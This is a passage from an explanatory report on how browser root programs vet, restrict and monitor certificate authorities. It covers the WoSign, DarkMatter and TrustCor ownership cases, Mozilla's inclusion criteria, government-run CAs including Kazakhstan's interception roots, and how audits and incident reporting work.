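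Google's practice also weakens the legal argument. Google publishes detailed criticism of the CAs it removes, although removal can damage a CA far more than a refused application can. It can do so largely because the evidence is already in public incident reports. A vendor that relies on a tip or an unproved suspicion has a stronger case for privacy, but it could still publish the general ground for refusal and withhold the evidence. This would help outsiders look for favouritism, a particular concern because some vendors run their own CAs.

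Even a public application may not stay readable. When Wilson proposed the new case reports, Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt asked whether they would still help someone trying to learn, twenty years later, why a browser came to trust a particular root. Wilson conceded that the web pages would probably change and agreed to attach a fixed copy to each announcement. That copy preserves the application as it stood when the discussion began, before any of the four vendors has decided.

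## Checking who owns and controls an authority

An applicant can document its practices in full and still hide who gives its managers orders. Audits aren't enough, because a CA with excellent controls can still issue a false certificate if its owner demands one. Root programs therefore start with what CAs declare about their owners. When someone doubts a declaration, staff and outside researchers check company registers, domain registration records, software code and press reports.

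Mozilla decided three major ownership cases between 2016 and 2022. In the first, it could prove that the certificate authority WoSign had misissued certificates. It later refused DarkMatter and removed TrustCor, although nobody had shown that either had misused a certificate.

### WoSign's hidden purchase of StartCom

In early 2016 Mozilla trusted both WoSign, a Chinese CA, and StartCom, an Israeli one. Its policy required CAs to report any change in who controlled their certificates or operations. When Mozilla's staff asked in February whether StartCom had a new owner, WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, denied that StartCom's legal ownership had changed. Eddy Nigg of StartCom described only a long-standing business relationship with WoSign.

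Markham (2016), in *WoSign’s Ownership of StartCom*, set out on Mozilla's behalf what the public registers of three countries showed:

1. On August 5, 2015, a company called StartCom CA Ltd came into being in Hong Kong. Wang was its only listed director, and WoSign held all 10,000 shares.
2. On August 21, a British company of the same name followed. The Hong Kong company appeared to own all of it.
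3. Around November 1, the 15 shareholders of the original Israeli company transferred all their shares to the British one, and Wang became the Israeli company's sole director.

Markham stressed that the purchase was legal and that none of this information was confidential. WoSign and StartCom had broken Mozilla's policy by not reporting the sale, and then denied it. StartCom had also made legal threats against a former employee who tried to publicize the sale. The two CAs had kept voting separately in the CA/Browser Forum, whose bylaws allowed affiliated companies only one vote, though their extra vote never decided a ballot. Wang replied that the transaction was unfinished and offered documents to prove it.

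Meanwhile, Mozilla was investigating false dates on WoSign's certificates. CAs had to stop using SHA-1, an ageing algorithm that might let attackers forge certificates, by January 1, 2016. Browsers planned to reject SHA-1 certificates dated after the deadline, but a CA could evade the block by backdating a certificate to December. Mozilla found three certificates with December dates that contained signed certificate timestamps from after January 1. A public log issues such a timestamp as a promise to record a certificate, and the CA must obtain it before signing the certificate that contains it. WoSign must therefore have signed all three after the deadline. Mozilla also had strong circumstantial evidence that WoSign had backdated about 60 more.

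WoSign first denied the backdating, then admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body. It had also issued several certificates for domains without authorization. The Register (2016) described one suspect certificate from StartCom that named the Australian payments company Tyro. WoSign later admitted that Wang had approved it, although he had told Mozilla's mailing list that the two CAs were independent.

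In its incident report, WoSign (2016) argued that some of the faults Mozilla listed broke no rule. That defence applies to one entry in Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, but not to the backdating or the denials. The entry concerns 1,132 SHA-1 certificates that stayed valid into 2017, and the Baseline Requirements only advised against issuing them.

Mozilla announced on October 24, in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), that Firefox would reject certificates from either CA dated after October 21 but continue to accept older ones. Mozilla cited the "levels of deception" by the combined company's representatives. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's faults. Both CAs could reapply with new roots. Google (2016) also withdrew trust, saying that WoSign had intentionally misissued certificates and that both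 managements had tried to mislead the browser vendors about the sale.

### DarkMatter and the reports of hacking

DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates, asked Mozilla in December 2017 to accept four of its root certificates. Firefox already accepted DarkMatter's certificates because QuoVadis, another certificate authority, had signed intermediate certificates for it. In early 2019 Reuters reported that an Emirati hacking operation called Project Raven had moved to DarkMatter in 2016, and that its operatives had broken into iPhones around the world. Their targets included the wife of a man jailed after a secret trial. The Intercept had published similar allegations about DarkMatter in 2016.

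Thayer (2019), who still ran Mozilla's CA policy, asked Mozilla's mailing list in *DarkMatter Concerns* whether to block DarkMatter's intermediates and refuse its roots. Thayer knew of no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but thought the reports made misuse likely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that DarkMatter would probably meet the technical standards eventually, and that those standards ignored an applicant's conflicts of interest. A company that intercepts traffic for governments has such a conflict, because it could use a trusted root to do so.

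DarkMatter denied the hacking and said its CA business, which it renamed DigitalTrust, was a separate legal entity. But it confirmed that one man, Faisal Al Bannai, controlled both businesses. During the debate, an outsider, Corey Bonnell, found that DarkMatter's certificates had serial numbers with less randomness than the rules required. Thayer considered this technical misissuance too minor to justify withdrawing trust.

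On July 9, 2019, Thayer recommended blocking the intermediates and refusing the roots, citing the risk to Firefox's users. He found the allegations credible because reputable outlets had published four extensively sourced articles over several years, and he doubted that two companies with the same owner could operate independently. He conceded that both sides had solid arguments and that every decision to withdraw trust was partly subjective.

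DigitalTrust protested the next day that Mozilla had let a single media allegation outweigh 508 audit controls, and accused it of bias against the Emirates. It demanded that Mozilla reverse the decision or publish its new standard and apply it to every CA with ties to a government or to cyber security work. The allegations came from four articles, though DigitalTrust maintained that all four repeated one claim from 2016. The demand for a standard was harder to answer, because Mozilla had published none that explained how much suspicion would disqualify a CA.

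Kathleen Wilson, who made the final decision, compared Mozilla to the guarantor of a large loan, who has almost no recourse if the borrower defaults and so should be very sure of the borrower beforehand. By that reasoning, the applicant has to earn confidence whether or not its critics can prove guilt. Wrongly accepting an applicant can also do more harm than wrongly refusing one. A refused company loses business, while a spy with a trusted root could target a few people and might escape notice for a long time. DigitalTrust could still sell certificates under an existing CA that checked the domains and held the private keys.

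DigitalTrust challenged the decision in its *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019), and Firefox's committee of technical leaders rejected the appeal seven months later. Rescorla (2020), in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal*, explained that audits were "a floor, not a ceiling". On corporate separation, the committee thought it reasonable to conclude that one company's alleged misconduct reflected on its sibling. It declined to consider an antitrust claim. The committee reviewed only whether Thayer had acted reasonably and did not investigate the hacking reports, so DigitalTrust did not get a second finding of fact.

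### TrustCor and the spyware company

TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama, was already in the root store when the evidence against it appeared. Joel Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, described in *concerns about Trustcor* (2022) how a study of phone apps had led to TrustCor. He and his colleagues had found spyware in a software kit that app makers built into their products. The kit came from another Panamanian company, Measurement Systems, and Vostrom Holdings had registered that company's internet domain. Vostrom, which did business as Packet Forensics and sold interception equipment to governments, had also registered trustcor.co, which led to TrustCor's website. Panama's company register listed identical officers for TrustCor and Measurement Systems, which had registered a month apart.

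Serge Egelman, another researcher, reported that a test version of MsgSafe, TrustCor's email app, contained the spyware kit in readable form, while every other copy the researchers had found was heavily disguised. This suggested that someone at TrustCor had unusual access to the kit.

Reardon said repeatedly that he had found no bad certificate, and he acknowledged that the links might be coincidences. But the connection to Packet Forensics was alarming because a trusted CA could supply false certificates for intercepting connections by posing as the other party. Packet Forensics had pitched police on its ability to do this, according to IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022), which summarized the Washington Post's reporting.

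Mozilla responded the day Reardon posted. It gave TrustCor two weeks to explain its ownership and the spyware, and announced in advance how it would act on the answer. TrustCor could keep its place if it showed that the accusations were "without merit". If the concerns proved valid but there was no evidence of misuse, Mozilla would stop accepting new certificates and let the existing ones expire. If there was evidence of misuse, Mozilla would remove TrustCor sooner.

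Rachel McPherson, who ran TrustCor's CA operations, answered that the company had abandoned the test app years earlier. She denied any overlap of officers and suggested that unknown people had set up American companies with names resembling those of TrustCor's owners, perhaps to defraud TrustCor. TechTarget reported that after further questions from Mozilla, Google and Apple, she appeared to concede several of the main points, including the shared officers and the spyware in the test app.

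Mozilla then stopped accepting TrustCor certificates dated after November 30, 2022. It distinguished the facts that TrustCor no longer disputed from links that remained unproved, and agreed that there was no evidence of misissuance. It acted because, in its view, a CA must not have close ties, through ownership and operation, to a company that distributes malware. Mozilla also weighed TrustCor's value to users. TrustCor had based its case for that value largely on MsgSafe, a supposedly secure email service, but Mozilla found that MsgSafe sent messages to its servers in readable form. Microsoft also dropped TrustCor.

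The evidence here was easier to check than the evidence against DarkMatter. Anyone could look up the officers or analyze the app, whereas the hacking reports relied largely on former insiders and on documents that only journalists had seen.

### Mozilla's written standard

Two months later Mozilla began to draft the kind of standard that DigitalTrust had demanded. Kathleen Wilson (2023), in *DRAFT*, wanted to make difficult decisions "more deterministic" and to turn away unsuitable applicants before public discussion. The result, Mozilla's *Root Inclusion Considerations*, has three categories:

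| Category | Consequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable behavior | Mozilla should refuse an applicant, and should remove an existing CA or reject its new certificates | Close ties to a spyware distributor; lying about a problem; repeating misissuance the CA claimed to have fixed |
| Concerning behavior | If several items apply, Mozilla may refuse an applicant; it should weigh an existing CA's risk against its value and may remove it | A mail-drop address; unclear ownership; a shell company that hides a relationship; an owner that also funds surveillance software |
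| Warning signs | An applicant must improve or Mozilla will refuse it | A low priority rank; slow or evasive answers; even one day between audit periods |

The first category requires only that Mozilla have "reasonable suspicion" that a CA has close ties, through ownership or operation, to a company engaged in malware, certain kinds of network surveillance or cyber espionage. Mozilla doesn't need proof of harm. In American law, reasonable suspicion lets the police stop and question someone but doesn't justify an arrest. Mozilla doesn't specify on its page how much evidence makes a suspicion reasonable. The decisions on DarkMatter and TrustCor would both fit the rule.

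A CA raises concern if it isn't fully open about who has control over it. Mozilla defines control as the direct or indirect power to do any of three things:

- direct the company's management, staff, finances or plans
- control the election of a majority of its directors
- vote the share of stock that counts as control under local law, "but in no case less than 10%".

Mozilla uses the ownership threshold set by local law, but never one below 10%, so owning 10% doesn't always amount to control. It would use 10% if the legal threshold were 5%, and 25% if it were 25%. Someone with fewer shares can still have control under either of the first two tests, for instance through a right to appoint the managers. The word "indirect" covers chains of holding companies like the one between WoSign and StartCom.

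Mozilla also considers whether a CA has a physical, financial or business connection to the government of a country that scores below 50 out of 100 on internet freedom or on the Corruption Perceptions Index. Higher scores are better on both scales. The connection is a concern only if the CA can't show that it has measures against corruption, such as certification under the international standard ISO 37001.

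### What the critics changed

The early draft lacked that last condition, so a connection to a low-scoring country was enough to count as concerning behavior. Steve Keller listed 20 CAs already in Mozilla's store that seemed to show at least one concerning behavior, 12 of them because of their country's scores. Wilson replied that one item alone would not endanger a CA, and asked whether the scores were useful. Cristian Garabet of certSIGN, a Romanian CA on Keller's list, objected that the wording seemed to cover any company with a branch in Romania, including global technology companies. He proposed an exception for CAs with anti-corruption measures, and Wilson added it on March 13, 2023, the day she removed the draft label.

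The exception suits the corruption index better than the freedom score. An anti-bribery certification is weak evidence that a CA could resist a government order to help with surveillance, yet it removes the concern under both scores.

Other critics worried about guilt by association. The first draft listed "network surveillance" and "cyber espionage" without defining them. Kurt Seifried noted that security companies monitor their customers' networks and watch criminal forums, so a CA could fail because a sister company did ordinary defensive work. Filippo Valsorda welcomed the strict wording. He argued that people disagree about whom it is right to watch, so a system that serves everyone can't include companies that watch anyone. Wilson narrowed the terms in two rounds, though a CA still answers for its corporate relatives. Surveillance now means intercepting or manipulating traffic, or collecting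 private information and passing it on, if this happens without permission or endangers someone's privacy or device. Espionage means seeking private information without the target's knowledge or permission, for personal, economic, political or military advantage.

Seifried also warned that a CA could always claim it had misspoken rather than lied. The page now applies to a CA that "appears to have" lied or deliberately broken a policy, so Mozilla doesn't have to prove intent. Wilson also made a change in the CAs' favour, specifying that a violation must concern the policy in force at the time.

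The current list omits a proposal that would have helped trace owners. Wilson asked whether to count it against a CA if it published no independently audited accounts. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert objected that only small subsidiaries of very large organizations would then qualify. Dennis Jackson replied that European law already requires such audits of all but small companies, and that even the Tor Project, a modest nonprofit, publishes them. At Thayer's suggestion, Mozilla can also refuse an applicant for reasons not on the list, so the list makes decisions more predictable without limiting Mozilla's discretion.

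### When a trusted authority changes hands

A CA can pass every check on its owners and then be sold. Under Google's current policy, CAs "MUST NOT assume trust is transferable". They must, where the law permits, give Google at least 30 days' notice of a sale or similar change, and Google can make them apply again. A buyer therefore can't be sure that Google will still trust the CA after the sale, even though that trust is the most valuable thing it is paying for.

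Mozilla's rule changed on July 1, 2026. The new section 8.1 covers changes in a CA's ownership or control and transfers of a root's private key (Mozilla, *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*). Under the proposal Ben Wilson explained that April in *MRSP 3.1* (2026), Mozilla would look for new risk in areas such as governance, staff, systems and audit coverage. Buying a CA as a going concern, without material changes to how it works, would not by itself count as added risk. If Mozilla found new or greater risk, it would hold a public discussion and could impose conditions or remove the roots. The CA would have to stop issuing certificates if the deal kept Mozilla from finishing its review or left concerns unresolved.

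With this test, Mozilla would have caught the sale of StartCom to WoSign, which then replaced the Israeli company's staff, systems and policies. Mozilla would find it harder to catch a surveillance firm that quietly bought an authority and left everything running as before, unless it counted the new owner itself as a risk.

### SECOM's cross-signature for an outside operator

Control can also spread without a sale when a CA signs an intermediate certificate for another company that holds the private key. Google requires three weeks' notice and its express approval before a CA extends Chrome's trust to an outside operator in this way. In August 2026, Google found that SECOM, a Japanese CA, had done so without approval.

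According to SECOM's *Missing Prior Notification and Approval for a Cross-Certificate*, the company signed two intermediates for Japan Registry Services (JPRS) in April 2024 under a new root that Chrome didn't trust, so Google's rule did not yet apply. That December, SECOM told Google it planned to cross-sign the new root with an older one that Chrome trusted. Google answered that no approval was necessary because SECOM owned both roots. SECOM confirmed this but didn't mention the JPRS intermediates under the new root. When SECOM issued the cross-signature in April 2025, Chrome began to accept the JPRS intermediates too.

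Google noticed 16 months later, while reviewing SECOM's records in the CCADB. Between the cross-signature and August 27, 2026, JPRS's two intermediates issued 53,962 website certificates. SECOM accepted that it had broken the rule and submitted the missing notice, but it refused to halt issuance or revoke the certificates. It argued that nobody had found a fault in them and that Google had approved other JPRS intermediates before. SECOM later acknowledged that it should have documented the risks of continuing more explicitly.

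SECOM blamed a review that had covered only the two certificates it was linking, not everything below them. In a second case, which became public on September 1, SECOM had issued five intermediates for Cybertrust Japan without Apple's approval. Google has encouraged SECOM to consider running its partners' issuing CAs itself, so that the company Google vetted would also hold the keys.

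## Handling authorities run by governments

Governments run CAs for ordinary purposes, such as securing ministries' websites or letting citizens file taxes online. Mozilla's *Government Certification Authorities*, an unfinished working draft, lists France, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Taiwan and Turkey among the governments that had a root in Firefox at the time. The root program already knows who controls such a CA, but a government that orders a false certificate may also control the networks that carry the victims' traffic. Removal is a weaker threat too, because a government CA has no commercial interest to lose.

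### Four possible answers

A root program can treat a government-run certificate authority (CA) like any other applicant, accept its certificates only for certain domains, require each CA beneath it to apply separately, or reject it.

Treating all CAs equally spares the program from deciding which ones count as governmental, which is unclear in many cases. HARICA belongs to a network of Greek universities, and LuxTrust began as a partnership between Luxembourg's government and financial firms. Governments can also put pressure on private CAs, so a rule aimed only at state-owned ones would miss part of the risk. But CAs under the same rules haven't always supplied the same evidence of compliance. *Name-constraining government CAs, or not* (Markham, 2015) listed ten CAs in Mozilla's program that might count as governmental. Two of them used auditors from other parts of their own governments,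 and four had not yet supplied an audit against the Baseline Requirements.

The second option is a name constraint, which limits the domain names a CA's certificates work for. The CA's own certificate can contain the limit, or the vendor can store a stricter one next to the root in the browser, as Google Chrome does. If a browser accepts a French root only for names ending in .fr, it rejects a google.com certificate issued under that root, even though the signature is genuine.

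Such a limit gives a state little power it didn't already have. Whoever runs a country's domain registry decides who holds each name and can change the records that CAs consult. As Mozilla points out in its draft, a registry could therefore get a foreign CA to issue a certificate for any site under its domain. For the same reason, limiting a CA to .fr would do little to protect a French site from its own government.

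Markham asked Mozilla's mailing list whether to constrain government CAs as a class. Ryan Sleevi objected that this would draw borders on the internet. If a country made its people use only approved CAs, for instance, they could no longer get certificates for names outside the domains those CAs were permitted to cover. Sleevi also thought it wrong to presume that companies are trustworthy and governments are not. Eric Mill, a US federal employee speaking in a personal capacity, replied that market forces and lawsuits have less influence on governments than on companies. Mill preferred to limit a government CA to the government's own sites, such as those under .gov.in, so that the limit would follow the boundary of an organization rather than a country.

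Mozilla repeatedly asked government certificate authorities to accept limits on the domains they could issue certificates for, but they usually answered that they also needed .com and .org. HARICA appears to have been the first to limit itself voluntarily, though it kept .org.

The third option suits a "super-CA", a root that signs other CAs' certificates only to show that the state has licensed them. Mozilla told India and Venezuela that each CA under their roots had to apply separately, and that it would consider the state's root only after all of them had succeeded. Each CA then has to produce its own audits, so a badly run CA can't gain trust through the state's signature. This approach requires a separate review for each CA, and it doesn't protect against a government that can give orders to all its licensees.

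Refusing all government-run CAs is the only option that gives the state no power over users by default. But people may still need the state's root to reach public services, and will install it themselves. A root installed by hand usually works for every website, with no audit and no name constraint. A general ban would also shut out governments whose CAs have done nothing wrong.

### France, India and China

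In December 2013 Google discovered false certificates for several of its domains, issued from an intermediate certificate under the root of ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI found that the French Treasury had used the intermediate certificate in a device that inspected encrypted traffic on a private network, with the users' knowledge. ANSSI blamed human error. Google, and later Mozilla, limited the root to the domains of France and its overseas territories, so their browsers would still accept certificates for government sites under .fr but reject another false certificate for google.com.

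In July 2014, Google found false certificates for its domains issued by India's National Informatics Centre, a government body that ran a CA under the state root. The state authority said that someone had compromised the centre's issuing process and that it knew of four false certificates, but Google had seen others, so the total was unknown. Google limited the Indian root in Chrome to seven domains, all under .in, including gov.in and nic.in. Microsoft had trusted the Indian root, which exposed people using Internet Explorer, or Chrome on Windows. Firefox users were safe because Mozilla was still waiting for the subordinate CAs to apply separately.

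China's CNNIC, which ran the .cn registry as well as a CA, received harsher treatment. In March 2015 Google found false certificates from MCS Holdings, an Egyptian firm to which CNNIC had given an intermediate certificate. MCS was supposed to issue certificates only for domains it had registered, but it put the intermediate's private key in a device that intercepted its employees' connections. Google removed CNNIC's roots but accepted its existing certificates for a limited time. Mozilla rejected CNNIC certificates dated from April 1 onward. CNNIC called Google's decision unacceptable.

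The French intermediate had also ended up in an interception device, yet France could still issue certificates for .fr. There was no public evidence that either government had ordered spying on outsiders. The main difference was that the French intermediate had stayed within the state's administration, while CNNIC had given an outside company the power to impersonate any site, restrained only by a contract. Limiting CNNIC to .cn would have contained further damage abroad, but CNNIC could still have delegated just as carelessly at home. Contractual limits failed again when ICP-Brasil issued a certificate for google.com.

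### Kazakhstan asks for a place in Firefox

In November 2015 Kazakhstan amended its communications law to require internet providers to use a "national security certificate" for encrypted traffic to and from other countries, so that the government could decrypt it. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov et al., 2020) reports that the authorities dropped the plan after several organizations sued.

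Around the same time, the State Technical Service, a government-run body, asked Mozilla to trust its root. The request, *Add Root Certification Authority of the Republic of Kazakhstan (root.gov.kz)* by seifullina_a, said the root would create a "common space of trust" within the country. The CA had no audit yet and planned to choose an auditor in 2016.

In *Nation State MITM CA's* (2016), Wouters asked Mozilla's mailing list how to deal with state interception. Jakob Bohm suggested trusting a root used for interception only for the state's own sites, such as those under gov.kz, so that people could use public services without exposing their other traffic. Wouters thought it simpler to refuse any CA that both issued interception certificates and served government sites. Peter Bowen wanted to apply the usual standard, because a CA that issues interception certificates can't be checking who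 controls each domain and should fail its audit. He noted an absurd loophole, in which a state that controls the network could alter websites' replies and then claim that it "controlled" every domain from its position on the network.

Kathleen Wilson began the normal checks but later closed the request because the CA's owner appeared to have used its certificates to intercept people's connections. The agency could reapply with a valid audit, though Wilson expected it to have great difficulty in public discussion. It reapplied through seifullina_a under the same title, citing a survey in which 57% of respondents favoured including the root. It still had no audit, and Mozilla closed the second request on the same ground.

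### What researchers measured in 2019

On July 17, 2019, Kazakh internet providers began telling customers to install a state root certificate called Qaznet Trust Network on every device. The mobile company Tele2 warned customers by text message that they would have trouble reaching some websites without it. Once a customer installed it, network equipment could present a false certificate for a site such as facebook.com, and the browser would still show its lock icon. The equipment could then read the traffic and pass it on to the real site over a separate encrypted connection.

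Sundara Raman and colleagues studied the system without asking anyone in Kazakhstan to take a risk. They first tested google.com and facebook.com from 52 small measuring devices in the country, and two of these received false certificates. They then found that they could trigger the interception from abroad, because it worked in both directions:

1. They found 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan with valid certificates.
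2. They connected to each server but named google.com or facebook.com in the unencrypted opening message. A reply signed by the Qaznet root showed that something along the route had intervened.
3. From North America, this happened with 459 servers, or about 7%. From a rented server inside Kazakhstan, it happened with 1,598, or 24%.
4. They repeated the connections with packets that expired after a set number of steps through the network. This traced the interception to Kazakhtelecom, the largest provider, which is state-owned.
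5. They tried the 10,000 most popular domains and found 37 that triggered a false certificate. Google owned 20, Facebook seven and the Russian company Mail.Ru seven. Twitter was among the other three.

The percentages describe servers and routes, so they don't show how many people the state spied on. The researchers asked some affected websites for figures, but none could share any. Providers had presented the certificate as protection against fraud, hacking and illegal content, but the targets were mostly social media and communication services, which fits surveillance better. The researchers saw no sign that the equipment changed what people read, though they couldn't rule this out.

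From July 23 the researchers repeated the test every ten minutes. The system stopped on July 26, resumed four days later with changes to its certificates, and shut down on August 7, after 21 days of intermittent use. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* attributes the halt to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who was facing an outcry, but notes that the law behind the certificate stayed in force.

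### Refusing a root and blocking one

No browser had trusted Qaznet by default, but that didn't protect people who installed it. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) explains that Chrome accepts roots added to a device so that developers can debug connections and companies can monitor their own networks. In Firefox, such a root also overrode pinning, a built-in record of which CAs may issue certificates for certain sites. Whoever controls a device can therefore still make the browser trust a root that it doesn't include by default.

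A vendor can block a certificate by adding it to a list of forbidden ones. The browser then rejects every chain that depends on that certificate, whatever the user's settings. Google blocked Qaznet through the list it already sends to Chrome, and also added the block to the source code that other browsers share with Chrome. Blocking is a stronger act than refusal because it overrules something the device's owner has done and can cut people off from websites they could reach the day before.

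Most of the specialists who debated this on Mozilla's mailing list in 2016 were wary of blocking. Peter Gutmann argued that users would switch to any browser that still worked, or fall back on unencrypted connections that anyone could read. Kai Engert replied that many popular sites no longer offered unencrypted connections, but feared that people would have to download specially modified software. When Wouters's thread revived in 2019, Matthew Hardeman warned that the state might release its own version of Firefox and neglect its security updates. Mill had raised a point of principle, saying that as far as he knew, Mozilla had only ever blocked certificates that threatened people who hadn't changed their list of roots.

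Phillip Hallam-Baker took the opposite view, that a browser should stop working when it can't connect without a third party listening in. Corey Bonnell pointed out that people would learn to ignore a permanent warning, which had looked like a compromise. By the time the warning appeared, the browser would also have sent the data that keeps users logged in to their accounts. Several people who said they were Kazakh citizens asked Mozilla to block the root. One, a software engineer, wrote that the authorities would use it to pursue innocent people for political reasons.

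Mozilla and Google blocked Qaznet on August 21, 2019, two weeks after the interception ended. IntelliNews' *Google, Mozilla and Apple block Kazakhstan “trust” certificate* reported that Apple would do the same in Safari. Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* justified the step by saying that people had no "meaningful choice" about installing the root. The measurements support this, since most of the targeted sites made browsers reject invalid certificates with no option to click past the warning. People therefore had to install the root and accept interception or give up the site.

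### The second attempt and its successors

In December 2020 Kazakh providers again told customers to install a state root, this time a new one. The digital ministry told Tech Monitor that installation was voluntary, that the root was part of a national defence against cyberattacks and disinformation, and that the state had used it only in an exercise on December 6. *Kazakhstan*, a study by the internet censorship measurement group OONI, quotes a more direct explanation from a representative of the State Technical Service, who said that about 70% of traffic was encrypted and that officials couldn't find prohibited content in it without interception.

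The vendors were quicker this time. On December 18, Erwin and Wilson (2020) announced in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla would all block the root, and advised anyone who had installed it to remove it and change their passwords.

Blocking one certificate doesn't stop a state from making another. After Kazakhstan regenerated its root certificate, Kathleen Wilson had to request a new entry on Firefox's list of forbidden certificates in *Add the regenerated version of the Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL*. The user "theuser" later reported another root in *Add New Kazakhstan Root Certificate to OneCRL*, and Mozilla labelled that entry "Kazakhstan MITM (#10)".

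In data from 2021 to 2024, OONI found false certificates for at least 14 domains, including Pinterest and several Russian news sites, on at least 19 Kazakh networks. The certificates were issued under four state roots, all of which Firefox already blocked. The blocks made those roots useless against Firefox users but didn't end the use of false certificates. Kazakhstan responded with new certificates, and the feared national browser doesn't appear in these records.

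### Russia's root and its domestic browsers

Russia created a state root in March 2022 because sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine had led Western CAs to stop serving some Russian organizations. Browsers would have begun to show warnings on those organizations' websites as their certificates expired, so the digital ministry offered free replacements under its own root. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, moved its websites to these certificates later that year.

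None of the four big vendors has put the Russian root on its list. People who use Chrome, Safari, Edge or Firefox must install it themselves or see a warning on sites that depend on it. Yandex Browser, a popular Russian product, accepts it by default. Yandex initially said it would accept the root only for sites on a published list, which works much like a name constraint.

The state could use the root to intercept traffic, as Kazakhstan did with Qaznet, but no interception on that scale has come to light. Blocking the root now would cut people off from their banks because of something the state might do. It would also achieve less than blocking did in Kazakhstan, since the government could direct people to a domestic browser they already know.

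### Who gets to overrule whom

Critics accuse American companies of overruling sovereign states. One participant in the 2019 debate wrote that it was hardly a browser's job to govern a state's citizens, and that the few people on a mailing list didn't represent a country's voters. The participant also argued that if Mozilla blocked one state's root, it would have to block the root of every other state that did the same thing.

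The vendors reply that they were protecting those citizens, and in Kazakhstan this argument is strong. Providers hid what the certificate did, people who refused it lost access to major sites, and researchers documented the interception. The state could still enforce its laws by other means, including blocking websites outright, which it continues to do. The vendors stopped it from using their software to read people's messages while the browser showed the connection as secure.

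Equal treatment is harder to judge, because no Western government has yet ordered its whole population to install such a root. Browsers have placed some limits on Western states, however. France's CA lost most of its reach after one incident, and in 2015 the US government's CA was still waiting for a place in Firefox. Hallam-Baker argued for consistency on practical grounds, saying that the FBI would demand whatever browsers allowed a police state to do.

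Mozilla says it should refuse CAs in regions that can't use the Common CA Database (CCADB), and CAs that can't sign a contract with a US company. The CCADB runs on software from the American company Salesforce, whose terms follow export law. The rule has a practical basis, since a root program can't supervise a CA that can't file its audits and disclosures. But it also means that US sanctions can exclude even a well-run CA, which can do nothing to fix the problem.

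The condition is listed under "unacceptable behavior", although it describes a CA's location and legal position. Ties to a government that forces people to install its root are listed only under the milder "concerning behavior". A CA that issued interception certificates would be removed anyway for breaking other rules. Smaller states can do little about such terms except build their own lists and browsers, whereas the European Union has used its law on website certificates to impose duties on browser vendors.

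## Monitoring authorities after admission

A root certificate can stay in Chrome for up to 15 years, but an admission review covers only what a CA shows when it applies. After that, root programs monitor their members through yearly audits of internal controls, public incident reports on faults that somebody has already noticed, and the Certificate Transparency logs, which let outsiders inspect the certificates themselves.

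### Yearly audits

Google requires a full audit of every CA at least every 365 days. The audit periods must follow one another without a gap, from the creation of the root's key until the CA destroys the key or Chrome drops the root. The CA pays the auditor and can hire a different one next time, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid conflict with the CA. Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign, only after WoSign had misissued certificates.

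Auditors see things that outsiders can't, such as how a CA guards its keys and whether its staff follow the written procedures. They test these controls on samples of records and don't recheck every certificate. The Baseline Requirements also require a CA to audit itself at least once a quarter by checking a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates it has issued since the last check. A sample of that size will probably reveal a fault that affects thousands of certificates, but it offers little protection against rare, targeted abuse. If there is only one false certificate, a 3% sample has a 3% chance of including it. If there are ten, the chance of including at least one is about 26%.

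Wilson reported in June 2025 that several audits had omitted CA certificates they should have covered. Some CAs thought a CA certificate needed an email audit only if they used it to issue email certificates, but the rule covers any CA certificate technically capable of issuing them. Other CAs had not clearly agreed on the scope with their auditors.

SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, describes a fault that one of WoSign's annual audits didn't report. WoSign had accepted control of a subdomain as proof of control over the whole domain. As a result, Stephen Schrauger, who administered the site med.ucf.edu at an American university, accidentally received a certificate for www.ucf.edu as well. He obtained two certificates for GitHub, the software-hosting site, to demonstrate the fault. WoSign learned of the GitHub certificates but didn't tell the browser vendors, and the incident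 became public only a year later.

Even a thorough audit comes late. If a CA makes a mistake on the first day of a year-long audit period, the report may not appear for another 15 months, because the CA has 92 days after the period ends to file it.

### Public incident reports

CAs must also report faults as they discover them. Any breach of the common rules, a root program's policy or the CA's own practice statement counts as an incident, and a CA must report its auditor's findings in the same way. CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2023), last revised in March 2026, set these deadlines:

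| Deadline | What the CA must do |
|---|---|
| 72 hours after learning of the incident | Publish at least a preliminary report, with the known impact and whether the problem is contained |
| 14 days after the first disclosure | Publish the full report |
| 7 days after a comment or question | Reply, if only to say when a full answer will come |
| 3 days after a planned fix changes, slips or is complete | Update the report |

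A full report must give the dates of the breach, the number of affected certificates and how many of them are still valid. It must also state whether the CA stopped issuing certificates, and identify the affected ones so that others can check the count. The CA then explains the causes and why nobody noticed sooner, and describes similar incidents from at least the past two years, including those at other CAs. Under the heading "Where we got lucky", the CA lists factors that limited the damage but might not do so next time. Every planned fix needs a due date and a way to judge whether it worked.

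Anyone with good evidence can open a report, and anyone can question the CA about it. A CA that misses a deadline for revoking certificates must file a separate report on the delay. A CA may report a security-sensitive fault privately, but must make the fault public after removing the danger.

The programs strictly enforce their reporting rules. The Chinese CA CFCA delivered a full report 14 days late and had to open a new incident about the delay. The company explained in *CFCA* by songxinlei that it had misunderstood the guidelines. NETLOCK filed an incident because an earlier report had listed its own related incidents but none from other CAs, an omission outside readers had pointed out.

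In March 2026 Wilson counted 75 compliance cases, which fall into these groups:

| Type | Cases |
|---|---|
| Audit findings (19), delays (1) and failures (1) | 21 |
| Misissued certificates: website (12), email (2) and CA (3) | 17 |
| Disclosure failures | 14 |
| Policy failures | 9 |
| Late revocation (3) and faulty revocation services (6) | 9 |
| Uncategorized | 5 |

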